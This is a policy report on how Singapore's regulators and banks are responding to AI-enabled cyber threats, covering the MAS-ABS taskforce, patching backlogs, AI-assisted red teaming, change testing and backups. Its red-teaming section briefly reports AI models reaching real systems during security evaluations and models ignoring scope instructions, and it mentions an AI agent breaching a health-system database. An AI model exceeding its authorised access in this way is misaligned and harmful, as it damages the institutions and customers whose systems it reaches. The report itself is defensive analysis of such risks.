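| Network for Electronic Transfers (NETS) | A debit payment network that shops use | Shops couldn't take those payments |
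| Banking Computer Services (BCS) | Clearing for transfers between banks, including instant ones | Transfers between banks would stall even if every bank's own systems worked |

When BCS or NETS fails, customers of every bank notice. Some of the members also back each other up. Since August 2025, Chia said, contactless NETS debit payments have been able to continue, up to a limit, while a bank's own systems are down. MAS is asking major banks to build something similar for their digital payments and transfers. An attacker who disabled both a bank and NETS would take out the normal service and its fallback, so it makes sense for the two to plan jointly.

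A small group also has practical advantages. If an AI tool gets into a bank's payment system, the bank will more readily tell seven other organisations than several hundred. Eight organisations can meet at short notice and agree on a trial without months of negotiation. If they protect the most connected parts of the financial system, institutions outside the group benefit too, because they use the same payment networks.

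It is less certain that these are the right eight. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA, 2026) and other regulators in the city warned in a July circular that an attack on one common party, such as a technology service provider, could spread across the financial system. They had just completed the first full run of an exercise to map such risks. By that reasoning, a cloud company or the supplier of software that several banks depend on could matter as much as a bank, but MAS and ABS named no such company.

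### What useful work would look like

The taskforce's first area of work is to help the industry share its experience of using AI in cybersecurity, and to bring in outside experts. This differs from sharing warnings about live attacks, which ABS told Reuters in April it was already helping its members do. For example, if an AI scanner raises 500 alarms about a bank's mobile app and 40 are real, the bank could share its method for filtering out the rest and save another bank weeks of work.

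Speed matters more than completeness when sharing warnings. *Sharing 'weak signals' early vital as cyber threat actors refine tactics* (Devaraj, 2026) describes the Digital Defence Hub, a Singapore platform for sharing threat information early. Darren Teo, who heads the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, said organisations had become more proactive about sharing "weak signals", or data that is suspicious but not yet proven malicious. Taskforce members could do the same. A bank that waits until it has confirmed an attack may warn the others too late, but too many weak signals would waste their analysts' time.

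Outsiders will see little of this, since details of a bank's weaknesses have to stay confidential. But MAS and ABS could publish how many institutions outside the taskforce received its material, and how soon after the original discovery they got it. Chia also promised that lessons from the AI-assisted red teaming at key institutions would reach the wider industry. A summary of common weaknesses, with no banks named, would be good evidence that those lessons are being shared.

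The second area combines training with proof-of-concept trials, which are small tests of whether a tool works before anyone relies on it. A good trial would run several tools on the same systems, in which the testers had planted some flaws. The testers would record how many flaws each tool found or missed, how many false alarms it raised, how long staff took to check them, and whether the tool disrupted anything. Even a poor result would be useful, because other banks would know not to buy the tool.

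The members are better placed than vendors to run such tests because they have realistic systems and no product to sell. Outsiders could learn very little from a statement that a trial was "successful" unless the members also published the method and the failures. MAS's separate trial of scam-detection models offers a modest standard for openness, because Chia said how many banks were taking part and when to expect findings. MAS and ABS have given neither detail for the taskforce's trials.

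The third area, guidance, is the easiest to check because it has to reach the people who are supposed to follow it. MAS and CSA have already told institutions to patch faster and use AI defensively, so repeating this would add little. Banks need help with harder decisions, such as how much testing they can skip before an emergency patch, who may approve skipping it, and what to switch off when no patch exists. Guidance is specific enough if two auditors applying it to the same bank reach the same verdict.

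The taskforce is also most likely to have influence through its guidance. MAS sits on the taskforce and could adopt its recommendations as supervisory expectations or write them into a binding notice. If language from the guidance appears in MAS's own documents, that will show the taskforce has changed what institutions must do.

As of early December 2026, four months after the announcement, the taskforce appears to have published no guidance, trial results or progress report. It may still be active, since much of its members' work may be confidential, but there is no public evidence that it has made any bank safer.

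### Who is missing

The taskforce has no stated power to make rules and no published budget or deadline, and MAS and ABS did not name a chair. The lack of rule-making power matters least, because MAS can already regulate every institution involved. The lack of a budget may not matter much either, since the large members can pay for trials themselves. Security staff are probably scarcer than money, because they also have to deal with a growing number of patches. Without a deadline, they can easily put off the taskforce's work to make urgent fixes.

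MAS and ABS named no foreign bank, insurer, cloud provider or AI developer. They said the members "include" those listed, so others may be taking part. Foreign banks are represented indirectly through ABS, which has more than 100 local and foreign members. Insurers have less representation because ABS represents commercial and investment banks, so MAS may be the only named member with regular responsibility for insurers.

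In July, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, called for a coordinated response from AI providers, software providers, security firms, open-source maintainers, financial institutions and authorities. Only the last two groups appear in Singapore's list. This is a serious gap if the list reflects the full membership, because banks depend on suppliers for many of their patches. The taskforce plans to consult outside cybersecurity and AI experts, but occasional briefings are no substitute for a standing agreement with a supplier about who gets a patch first.

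Smaller institutions could benefit from the taskforce's guidance and from any tools it tests and finds to work, but only if they can use them. A process that DBS can run with a large security department may be impossible at an insurer that has a handful of IT staff and may rely on suppliers for most of its systems. Such a firm would get more from a short list of settings to change, questions to ask its suppliers and tools it can run without specialists. The taskforce could find out what is practical by including a few small firms in its trials, but MAS and ABS have not said whether it will.

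### Access to restricted models

The trials will be most useful if the taskforce can test the strongest models, since attackers may soon be able to do what those models can. In May the government knew of no local bank with access to Mythos. In late June the US government allowed Anthropic to release a successor, Mythos 5, to more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to ‘trusted partners’* (2026). None of Singapore's three big banks appears to have been publicly confirmed as one of them.

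The lack of Mythos is unlikely to hold the taskforce back, because the banks can use comparable models or apply to Anthropic themselves. The larger problem is that access depends on decisions made abroad. If Anthropic needed permission from the US government in June, a Singapore bank can't be sure of getting the next model on time or of keeping access to it.

The ESRB raised the same concern for Europe, warning that the concentration of leading AI providers outside the EU creates "strategic dependency and geopolitical risks". Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K Shanmugam, made a similar point on 13 October after meeting companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies," he said, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). He mainly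 asked for early warnings and immediate transparency when something goes wrong. An OpenAI agent had breached an Australian health-system database earlier in the year.

Shanmugam compared the most advanced cyber tools to powerful weapon systems and argued for care over who gets them and on what conditions. Banks could have a good chance of access under that approach, since they are regulated, easy to identify and important to defend. The national cybersecurity strategy launched the same day aims to use the "best available" AI models for defence, as CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026) reported. It is unclear whether that will help banks get access.

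The lack of foreign banks on the taskforce's list also matters here. JPMorganChase, which operates in Singapore, was one of Anthropic's first partners and so has had months of experience with Mythos. If its agreement with Anthropic allows it to share general lessons, the taskforce could learn from it without having access to the model.

### How other authorities organised their response

The United States moved first. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered Wall Street leaders at the Treasury. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the two officials wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks and were taking precautions. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another event. Kevin Hassett,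 the White House economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

Officials can arrange a meeting like this in days, and it gets the attention of people who control budgets, but it gives supervisors nothing to check afterward. Seven weeks later, US regulators had still set no formal expectations (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*).

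South Korea also responded with a meeting, but with security specialists. *Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks* (Murdoch and Ngui, 2026) cited a Yonhap report that the Financial Services Commission had held an emergency session in mid-April with chief information security officers from banks and insurers. Yonhap relied on unnamed industry sources, but the Financial Supervisory Service confirmed that it had met security officials from financial firms that week. Because it included insurers, the emergency session had a wider reach than Singapore's taskforce appears to have, judging by its list of members.

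The European Central Bank (ECB) asked for much more. On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the banks it supervises directly. *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit* (Colliander, 2026) puts their number at about 110. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) points out that they include the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, so some American banks had to answer to the ECB before their own regulators had set any formal expectations.

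*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) gave each bank until 31 October to submit an action plan with specific measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. Buch wanted banks to focus in the short term on faster patching, better detection and supplier risks, starting with systems exposed to the internet. The ECB will compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. It postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up staff.

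The action plans that Chia said MAS would require from key institutions, rather than the taskforce, are Singapore's closest equivalent to Buch's letter. The plans and the taskforce would work well together. MAS could see from the plans which problems are common, including ones that no bank would volunteer in a meeting, and the taskforce could then run trials on them. Singapore's banks might also welcome relief from other supervisory work, which Chia's speech did not mention.

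European supervisors also publish figures that outsiders can track. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. Those figures don't show whether the July letter worked, but they provide a baseline for next year's review. MAS could publish similar figures for Singapore without identifying any bank.

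In the UK, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI in May. By June, an industry group called CMORG had published guidance for firms on the subject, which Buch listed among her references. The guidance is marked as free for anyone to share. British firms therefore had public, sector-specific guidance before Singapore announced its taskforce, and the taskforce could adapt it.

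Hong Kong's arrangement is the most like Singapore's. HKMA said in April that it would form a public-private taskforce and gave details on 2 June in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026). Its members are financial authorities and institutions, government departments and cyber experts. One of its main aims is to stop some institutions from knowing less than others as events move quickly in several countries. HKMA promised to share key findings with the wider industry "in a timely manner".

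In the same circular, HKMA told all the banks it supervises to review their defences, their recovery plans and their suppliers' ability to withstand attacks. It is also working with a group under the Hong Kong Association of Banks to develop a framework for testing how well a bank copes after attackers have got in. HKMA aimed to start a first test run with selected institutions in late 2026. Outsiders can judge progress against that date, but MAS and ABS have yet to provide one for any of their taskforce's work.

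## Finding and fixing weaknesses faster

To reduce the risk from AI-assisted attacks, a financial institution must list the systems outsiders can reach, search those systems and their code for flaws, rank the findings, install patches, and shield whatever it can't patch yet, in that order. AI has made searching much easier, so repairs are now the main difficulty. An institution that buys a better search tool but adds no repair capacity mostly gets a longer list of flaws it lacks the staff to fix.

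### What MAS and CSA asked for

MAS does not appear to have published the text of the advisory it sent to all financial institutions on 17 April 2026. The fullest public account is in Waystone's *Regulatory Updates April 2026* (2026), so the details below rely on a compliance firm's paraphrase.

| Area | What MAS advised |
| --- | --- |
| Basic security | Require a second proof of identity at login, especially for powerful accounts; patch promptly; divide the network into separate parts |
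| Patching | Check whether current policies can keep pace with faster attacks; list external-facing systems and open-source components; protect systems by other means when a patch has to wait |
| Resilience | Keep backups that nobody can alter, test recovery, and plan for enough security staff over a long period |
| Defensive AI | Consider AI for checking and ranking findings, reviewing code, simulating attacks and responding to incidents |
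| Cooperation | Share signs of attacks through trusted groups, including signs that involve suppliers |
| New models | Follow AI developments and seek timely access to defensive tools |

By this account, MAS set no time limit for installing a patch, so each institution has to judge whether its own policy is fast enough. Chia later said MAS had also wanted institutions to "widen the use of available advanced models" for finding flaws.

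Nine days before that advisory, MAS sent another on ordinary cyber security. It drew on successful breaches over the past year, and Waystone reports that in several of them the organisation had put business performance and convenience ahead of security. MAS wanted senior management to approve any important trade-off of this kind. That advice still matters because, as the NCSC found in November, AI-assisted attackers have mostly exploited familiar mistakes.

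In CSA's letter of 5 May to the boards of critical infrastructure owners, David Koh, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity, warned them that the assumptions behind their controls and incident plans "may no longer be valid". According to Oh, CSA wanted each board to commission a review of five matters:

- whether risk assessments take AI-enabled attacks into account
- whether the organisation can see all its critical systems and its dependence on suppliers
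- whether it fixes flaws and responds to incidents quickly enough
- whether it properly controls its own AI tools
- where AI could strengthen its defences, including through a review of code security.

Management should then draw up plans to close any gaps and spend more on security if necessary. Siew (2026) pointed out in *Singapore tells banks, key infrastructure operators to beef up defence* that CSA set no deadline for the review. CSA's technical advisory of 15 April isn't binding, but Baker McKenzie recommended that organisations compare their defences with it and document what they do. That is sensible advice for a bank, which may later have to explain to MAS why it postponed a patch.

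### Listing the systems that outsiders can reach

Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, told Parliament in May that most breaches begin with assets nobody is managing. His examples, reported by Oh, include forgotten internet-facing systems, third-party software, and "shadow" cloud accounts, which staff open without the IT department's knowledge. An AI search can't find weaknesses in these if the bank doesn't know to include them. For example, a bank might search its payment app every night and still lose customer records through an old test server that a project team never switched off.

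Banks usually find unknown systems by regularly scanning their networks and comparing the results with an inventory of the systems they believe they have. If a scan finds a system that isn't in the inventory, somebody has to take charge of it or shut it down. A system that appears only in the inventory may have been retired, or the scan may have missed it. MAS asked for both the scans and the comparison in its advisory of 8 April. It also encouraged institutions to consider attack surface management, a service that looks for an organisation's public systems from the outside, as an attacker would.

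Development and test systems need special attention because staff often protect them less carefully than the live service. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told organisations to find every one that faces the internet and either restrict access to it or disconnect it immediately.

The inventory also has to cover the components inside each system. When someone publishes a flaw in an open-source library, a bank needs to know which of its products, including those it bought, contain that library. MAS's proposed changes to its technology-risk notices would require this. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS proposes to amend notices on technology risk management* (2026) lists IT asset management first among the proposals, and GRC Report's *Singapore Moves to Close the Gaps Between Technology Governance & Operational Reality* says the inventory would include open-source software. In GRC Report's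 view, few of the proposals would surprise a technology-risk executive, and the real change is that guidance would become mandatory.

A bank can test whether its inventory is good enough, even though the inventory is never finished. A new external scan should find no system without a named owner. When a flaw in a common component is announced, staff should be able to say the same day where the bank uses that component.

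### Searching with AI

AI tools can search for weaknesses mainly by reading a program's source code or by testing a running system from outside. Reading the code can catch a flaw before the program goes into use, when fixing it requires no emergency patch. But it works best on software the bank wrote itself, because suppliers often keep their code secret. Testing a running system also reveals weaknesses that aren't in the code, such as a careless setting or a weak password. CSA recommended continuous AI-assisted scanning for all of these weaknesses.

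Singapore's government is developing its own tools for finding flaws and testing patches, partly to avoid depending on any single outside provider. Oh reported that the government was piloting them internally in May and planned to offer them to critical infrastructure owners when they were ready.

False reports can waste the time that AI saves. AI findings vary widely in quality, depending heavily on how thoroughly they are checked before they reach the people who must fix the flaws. In Anthropic's scan of open-source software, reviewers confirmed as real about nine in ten of the serious-looking findings they checked. Public reports to curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, were much less reliable. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that fewer than one in twenty submissions to its bug bounty in 2025 described a genuine vulnerability, and he blamed much of the decline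 in quality on AI-written reports. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. But in autumn 2025, curl had also fixed dozens of bugs that a researcher found with AI tools.

On 8 April, MAS encouraged institutions to consider measures including bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The curl case suggests that a bank should prepare for a flood of poor reports before it opens a bounty programme. It could require reproducible evidence with each report and stop accepting reports from people who repeatedly send false ones.

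The same discipline helps with a bank's own tools. Before a finding goes to developers, a second tool or a person should reproduce the problem in a test copy of the system. AI can do some of this checking, as MAS suggested in its advisory. To judge a search tool, a bank should count how many findings were confirmed and how many hours the checking took, because the total number of findings is a poor measure of the tool's value.

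### The red-teaming requirement

Since 1 July, key financial institutions have had to conduct AI-assisted red teaming on their critical internet-facing systems. Chia said they would need to use advanced AI models to identify "attack paths" that could let criminals disrupt critical services or access sensitive customer data.

An attack path is a series of weaknesses that an intruder could use one after another. For example, a public website might reveal too much about an internal system, that system might have a poorly protected account, and the account might be able to read customer records it doesn't need. Each weakness could look minor if reported separately, but together they give the intruder access to the records. Fixing any one of them may block the path, so the bank can start with the easiest.

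This focus on paths is the main difference from an ordinary penetration test, though practitioners use the terms loosely.

| | Ordinary penetration test | AI-assisted red teaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main question | What weaknesses can a tester exploit in this system? | Could an attacker stop a critical service or reach customer data? |
| Usual scope | One application or network, agreed in advance | Any authorised route from the critical internet-facing systems |
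| Who searches | Skilled testers with conventional tools | Skilled testers and advanced AI models |
| Useful result | A list of confirmed weaknesses | The paths that worked, where defences stopped the others, and whether staff noticed |

AI helps mainly by following more leads, at a modest cost, while a human team with three weeks follows those that look most promising. AISI's tests on simulated networks suggest that the best models can now complete long attack paths without help. A bank may still need special access to use them this way, because the ordinary versions refuse some security work.

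MAS's version may be narrower than a traditional red-team exercise. Traditional teams sometimes begin by deceiving an employee or entering a building, whereas Chia mentioned only internet-facing systems. A bank that passes could therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who deceives an employee over the phone.

MAS has not published a list of the institutions that must comply, a deadline for the first exercise, or a schedule for repeating it. It also hasn't said publicly which models count as "advanced", whether a bank's own staff may run the test, whether the test must take place on live systems, or how soon the bank must fix what it finds. Waystone's *Regulatory Update APAC, July 2026* (2026) lists several MAS publications from that month but not this requirement. MAS may have sent it directly to the institutions concerned, though the roundup could easily have left it out.

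These gaps make it hard to judge how demanding the requirement is. One bank might give a strong model and an experienced team a month to look for paths across all its critical services. Another might run a weaker model against a single website for a day. Without the requirement's text, outsiders can't tell whether the second bank would comply.

Chia promised to share lessons from these exercises with the wider industry but did not explain how or when. Another bank would benefit most from knowing the type of weakness, how to check for it and what fixed it. If the weakness is in a product that many banks use, the supplier needs to be told first and given time to prepare a patch, because an earlier warning to hundreds of institutions could leak to attackers.

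### Keeping the test under control

A red-team exercise has an AI model try to break into a bank's systems, so a badly controlled exercise could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In the summer of 2026, models from four leading AI companies reached real systems during security evaluations. MAS has not said publicly what safeguards it requires, but the main ones are well established.

Testers need written permission that names the systems they may test, the dates and the actions they may take. If a system runs on equipment owned by a cloud company or another supplier, the bank should get that company's agreement too. An AI model may misread or ignore a written instruction to stay within the scope, so the bank should also block the model's network access to everything outside it. The bank also needs a quick way to stop the test, and somebody on duty with the authority to do so.

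CSA has given similar advice about autonomous agents in general. Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents* reports that CSA recommended human approval and "least privilege" for the agent OpenClaw. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI*, an addendum to its guidelines on securing AI systems, offers controls for each stage of an agent's development, and its examples include coding assistants.

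To protect customers, the bank can run most of the exercise on a copy of the system filled with invented records. If part of it has to run on the live system, testers should stop once they have shown that they could reach the data, without opening or copying it. The bank also needs to know what information the AI company keeps. A model that runs on the company's servers may receive the bank's code, its network layout and a growing list of ways to break in, which would be valuable to a criminal.

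A person should approve any step that might interrupt a service, change data or lead into another system. Harmless steps should go ahead automatically, because someone who receives 300 requests in an afternoon will start approving them without reading.

After the test, the bank needs a record of what the model did so it can retry the successful attack paths once it has fixed the weaknesses, and remove anything the test left behind. A MAS white paper offers a useful example, although it covers AI agents that carry out financial tasks, not red teaming. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, the white paper's framework defines how an agent's actions are authorised, what triggers human oversight, and what the system records at each decision.

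### Ranking the findings

When a bank has more findings than it can fix, the severity ratings that come with them are a poor basis for choosing which to fix. Garrity found that Claude rates far more flaws as high or critical than the software's maintainers do, and the ratings don't help a bank set priorities if nearly every flaw is rated urgent.

The bank's own circumstances are a better guide to which flaws to fix first. A moderate flaw in a public login page may deserve attention before a critical one in a machine that only three employees can reach. The ranking should depend on whether outsiders can reach the flaw, what they would gain, and whether another defence stands in the way. A flaw that attackers are known to be using should move to the top, because attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws.

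The bank doesn't get that signal for flaws in software it wrote itself, because nobody outside will publish a warning and attackers who find a flaw will keep quiet. The bank has to judge for itself how easily someone else could find and use the flaw. If a widely available model found it in an hour, the bank should assume that an attacker's model can do the same.

### Patching, and shielding what has to wait

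CSA wants organisations to treat serious flaws as urgent security incidents, not routine maintenance. It advised them to simplify approvals, install patches automatically where they can, and check beforehand that a patch works with their systems. Its most immediate instruction was to fix all high- and critical-severity flaws on internet-facing systems.

Many organisations were slow to fix known weaknesses even before frontier AI arrived. In its *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the US telecoms company Verizon examined known flaws in equipment at the edge of company networks, such as the gateways staff use for remote access. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of them over the year, and the median fix took 32 days. Banks probably do better than the average company, but MAS publishes no figures to confirm this.

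When a patch isn't available or needs more testing, the bank can use a compensating control. MAS mentioned virtual patching, in which a filter in front of the system blocks requests that would trigger the flaw. The bank can also switch off the affected feature or let only known users connect. Waystone describes virtual patching as a temporary measure because the flaw is still there. Attackers may find a way around the filter, and a badly written filter may block real customers.

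Temporary shields also tend to become permanent, because a flaw that no longer looks urgent gets lower priority. A bank can guard against this by giving every shield an owner and an expiry date.

The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) research paper *Frontier and agentic AI* gives a useful name, "time to verified exposure reduction", to what a bank should measure. On a natural reading, the clock stops only when someone has confirmed that attackers can no longer use the flaw. This is a stricter test than recording when a patch was approved or when most machines had received it. If a bank patches 199 of its 200 servers in two days and forgets the last one for a month, its exposure lasted a month. A shield that works also shortens the measured time, even though it would not appear in a count of patches.

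### An illustrative example

A hypothetical bank that receives 400 findings a month and can fix 250 adds 150 to its backlog each month. After six months, the backlog is 900, and if the bank handles findings in the order they arrive, a new one waits more than three and a half months for attention. After a year, the backlog is 1,800 and the wait is more than seven months.

At the error rate in Anthropic's checked sample, about 38 of the 400 reports would be false. Discarding them leaves 362 real flaws, and the backlog still grows by 112 a month. The rest of the example ignores false reports to keep the arithmetic simple.

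Suppose that 60 of the 400 are urgent because outsiders can reach them and they threaten a critical service. If the bank picks 250 to fix without ranking them, it will on average fix 37 or 38 of the urgent flaws and leave 22 or 23 open each month. If it ranks them, it can fix all 60 and still have time for 190 others. The backlog grows just as fast, but the flaws in it are less urgent. The bank has to keep checking them, because some will become urgent when attackers learn to use them.

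To stop the growth, the bank can look for fixes that solve several problems at once. If 180 of the findings come from 30 outdated components, and upgrading each component removes all of its flaws, the bank has 30 upgrades and 220 separate fixes to make, which matches its capacity of 250. But an upgrade usually takes more work than a single fix, so the bank might still fall somewhat behind.

Speed is a separate problem. Suppose the bank installs patches 14 days after a supplier publishes them, and attackers have a working exploit after 3 days. Each flaw then leaves the bank exposed for 11 days. With 60 urgent flaws a month, that adds up to 660 "flaw-days" of exposure. Suppose also that the bank can shield 50 of the 60 flaws, and the shields work.

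| What the bank does | Flaw-days of exposure a month |
| --- | --- |
| Patches everything on day 14, with no shields | 660 |
| Shields 50 flaws on day 5 | 210 |
| Shields 50 flaws on day 2 | 110 |
| Shields 50 flaws on day 2 and patches the other 10 on day 7 | 40 |

Shielding 50 flaws by day 2 removes five-sixths of the exposure, even though the bank patches no faster. The bank can then save emergency patching for the 10 flaws it can't shield, and rushing 10 changes is much safer than rushing 60.

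The example overstates the risk from most flaws, because attackers never build exploits for them, but it is optimistic about the flaws they do exploit. Mandiant estimated that in 2025 attackers started using a flaw seven days before the patch came out, on average. With that head start, a 14-day patch cycle means 21 days of exposure, and even a bank that patches on the day of release is exposed for a week. A shield doesn't help until defenders know about the flaw, so until then the bank depends on its other defences. ABS's director, Ong-Ang Ai Boon, said in April that local banks had improved their monitoring and incident response, according to Reuters.

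### Flaws that only a supplier can fix

A bank can reorganise its own repair work, but it can't patch a product whose code belongs to someone else. This is a serious limit because, in Anthropic's results, companies fixing their own code worked far faster than the open-source maintainers everyone else depends on.

Better search tools could lengthen the queue at suppliers. If ten banks scan the same product and each reports the same 50 flaws, the supplier has 500 reports to read before it can start repairs. The banks could avoid this by comparing findings and sending one report for each flaw, with evidence. The taskforce could coordinate this, but MAS and ABS have not said it will.

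Old technology is even harder to fix, because the maker may have stopped issuing patches. In June the intelligence partners of the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) warned that AI was already helping attackers find weaknesses and develop exploits. They singled out critical systems built on "legacy or unsupported technology", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs the future of cyber threats* (2026). A shield gives institutions time to replace such a system, but it can't substitute for the missing patch.

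Singapore's government plans to put more pressure on suppliers. Digital Watch's *Singapore to update cybersecurity standards and vendor obligations amid AI-enabled threats* reports that it will review and update vendors' obligations and its cybersecurity standards. Until the changes take effect, a bank with an unpatched product can press the supplier for a patch date, shield the system, isolate it from the rest of the network, or stop using it. If the bank keeps the system running because customers need it, MAS's advice of 8 April implies that senior management, not the IT team, should approve that decision.

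## Testing changes, recovering systems and managing suppliers

A bank that installs patches faster will break its own systems more often unless it gets better at testing changes and reversing bad ones. It also needs a way to restore services after an attack gets past its defences. In July Chia said MAS would "soon" issue supervisory expectations on these abilities for key financial institutions, but MAS does not appear to have published any by early December 2026.

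### The plans that MAS wants

Key institutions will submit assessments and action plans covering patching, testing and recovery, and Chia wanted these to be based on a risk assessment framework. He gave no deadline, whereas the European Central Bank gave its banks until 31 October to submit similar plans. MAS may since have sent its expectations to the institutions privately.

MAS can check a plan only if the bank commits to a result by a certain date. The figures in these examples are invented.

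| Ability | Too vague to check | Possible to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patching at scale | "We will speed up patching" | From 1 April, patch or shield every urgent flaw in an internet-facing system within three days, and report the slowest case each month |
| Testing changes | "We will strengthen testing" | By 30 June, run automatic tests of the 20 most common customer transactions before every release, and report how many releases still cause an incident |
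| Restoring services | "We will improve our backups" | Twice a year, rebuild the payment system from backup on clean machines, and report how long it took and what data was missing |

The bank should report its slowest case because an average can hide a server that staff forgot. Each commitment also needs a budget and a named person in charge. MAS has proposed a similar requirement in its planned amendments to its binding technology-risk notices. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, institutions would have to keep a register of material IT risks, with an owner and a remedy for each.

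The commitments also have to be compatible. If a bank promises to patch 60 urgent flaws a month but can test only one change a day, it will miss its target or skip tests. MAS can find other problems by comparing different banks' plans, which no single bank can do. For example, five banks might all plan to call the same specialist firm after an attack, and that firm might have enough staff to help only two.

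MAS could publish the common weaknesses without naming anyone. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority did something similar in *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, where it shared what it had learned about how firms use, test and prepare for frontier models, with smaller firms particularly in mind.

### Why fast patching conflicts with careful testing

A patch can remove a flaw and still cause an outage, because other software may depend on the behaviour that the patch changes. To catch this, a bank installs the patch on a copy of the system, runs ordinary transactions through it, and checks the systems that send it data or receive data from it. It may also simulate a busy payday. The flaw remains on the live system while the bank runs these tests.

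Law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *What's been going on?* (2026) warned that existing timelines for testing and deploying patches were unlikely to be good enough. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, was more worried about how faster patching would affect banks' operations. He expected "operational and resilience challenges" if institutions could not adapt how they change, test and recover their systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

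In July 2024, CrowdStrike, a US security company, sent a faulty update of threat-detection data to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of some systems. In its review, CrowdStrike blamed a bug in the program that checked such updates before release. The company withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

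CrowdStrike had sent the update to customers everywhere without trying it on a small group first. It was a detection update, not a patch, so the case isn't evidence of how often hurried patches cause outages. But both kinds of update have to arrive quickly, and both can disable the systems they are meant to protect.

MAS currently allows each critical system up to four hours of unscheduled downtime in any 12 months. To see how the conflict might play out under this limit, suppose a bank makes 120 urgent changes a year to one critical system. With full testing, 1 change in 100 causes an outage, and with shortened testing, 3 in 100 do. Each outage lasts two hours unless the bank has prepared a quick way to reverse the change.

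| Approach | Expected downtime a year | Chance of exceeding four hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full testing, two-hour repairs | 2.4 hours | 12% |
| Shortened testing, two-hour repairs | 7.2 hours | 70% |
| Shortened testing, reversal in 15 minutes | 54 minutes | Close to zero |

In this example, the bank gains more from learning to reverse a change quickly than from testing it fully. MAS's proposals would require institutions to test all changes to critical systems before using them, assess the effects on connected systems, and have a way to recover if something goes wrong. A bank therefore couldn't install an emergency patch untested, though it could presumably run a shorter test than usual.

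Removing a patch brings back the flaw it fixed, so the bank needs another safeguard ready beforehand. Some changes are also hard to undo. If an upgrade converts customer records to a new format, the old version may be unable to read records created after the upgrade.

A staged release reduces the harm from a bad patch. The bank installs it on 1 server in 20, watches for errors, and continues only if it finds none, so a mistake affects about 5% of customers. One of MAS's proposals could discourage this. MAS noticed that some institutions left partial and intermittent disruptions out of their downtime figures, and it wants the notices to state explicitly that these count. That would close a loophole, but if an hour's trouble for 5% of customers uses up as much of the downtime allowance as an hour's trouble for everyone, a bank gets less credit for a cautious release. Counting partial disruptions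 in proportion to the customers affected would avoid this, though it would be harder to audit.

MAS asked in the consultation whether the phrase "partial or intermittent disruption" was clear enough, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Proposes Amendments to Notices on Technology Risk Management*. The limit covers only unscheduled downtime, so a bank can presumably announce a short overnight closure for patching without it counting towards the limit.

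### Restoring data after an attack

MAS proposes that institutions keep an immutable or offline backup of any data crucial to their services, because intruders who want to extort money from a bank have good reason to destroy its backups along with its live data. Nobody, including an administrator, can alter or delete an immutable backup for a set period, while an offline backup has no connection to the network.

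An immutable backup is quick to update and restore, but it stays connected to the network, so an attacker might find a flaw in the storage system itself. An attacker can't reach an offline copy over the network, but the copy is usually older and slower to restore. Rajah & Tann Asia notes that MAS asked whether to require backups that are both immutable and offline, and whether to prescribe how often institutions make them. The cost of both protections seems justified for a large bank's account records but would be harder to justify for a small financial adviser. The notices cover financial advisers too, along with insurers, credit bureaus and trust companies.

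How often a bank backs up its data determines how much it can lose. If the last backup was at 2 a.m. and an attacker corrupts the data at 4 p.m., the bank must reconstruct 14 hours of transactions from other records, such as those of payment networks.

The newest backup may also be unsafe. An intruder who spent three weeks inside the network before striking could have planted a way back in, and every backup from those weeks might contain it. The bank should therefore keep older copies and restore only the data, onto machines rebuilt from trusted software. Early detection makes this much easier. MAS found that inadequate monitoring, late detection or slow response had caused a number of major incidents. It proposes that institutions monitor all critical systems continuously, with set thresholds for alerts.

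Time is often the hardest constraint. Copying 100 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours at full speed, so a bank with that much data would far exceed the four-hour limit before checking any records. For ordinary equipment failures, banks avoid this delay by running a second system that continuously copies the live one and can take over in minutes. But if an attacker corrupts the live data, the second system copies the corruption, so a bank also needs the protected backup.

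After a destructive attack, the bank can't restore everything within four hours, but it may be able to restore the data customers need most. If balances and recent payments take up 5 terabytes, copying them takes a little over an hour. The bank has to decide in advance what to restore first, and store that data so that it can be restored separately.

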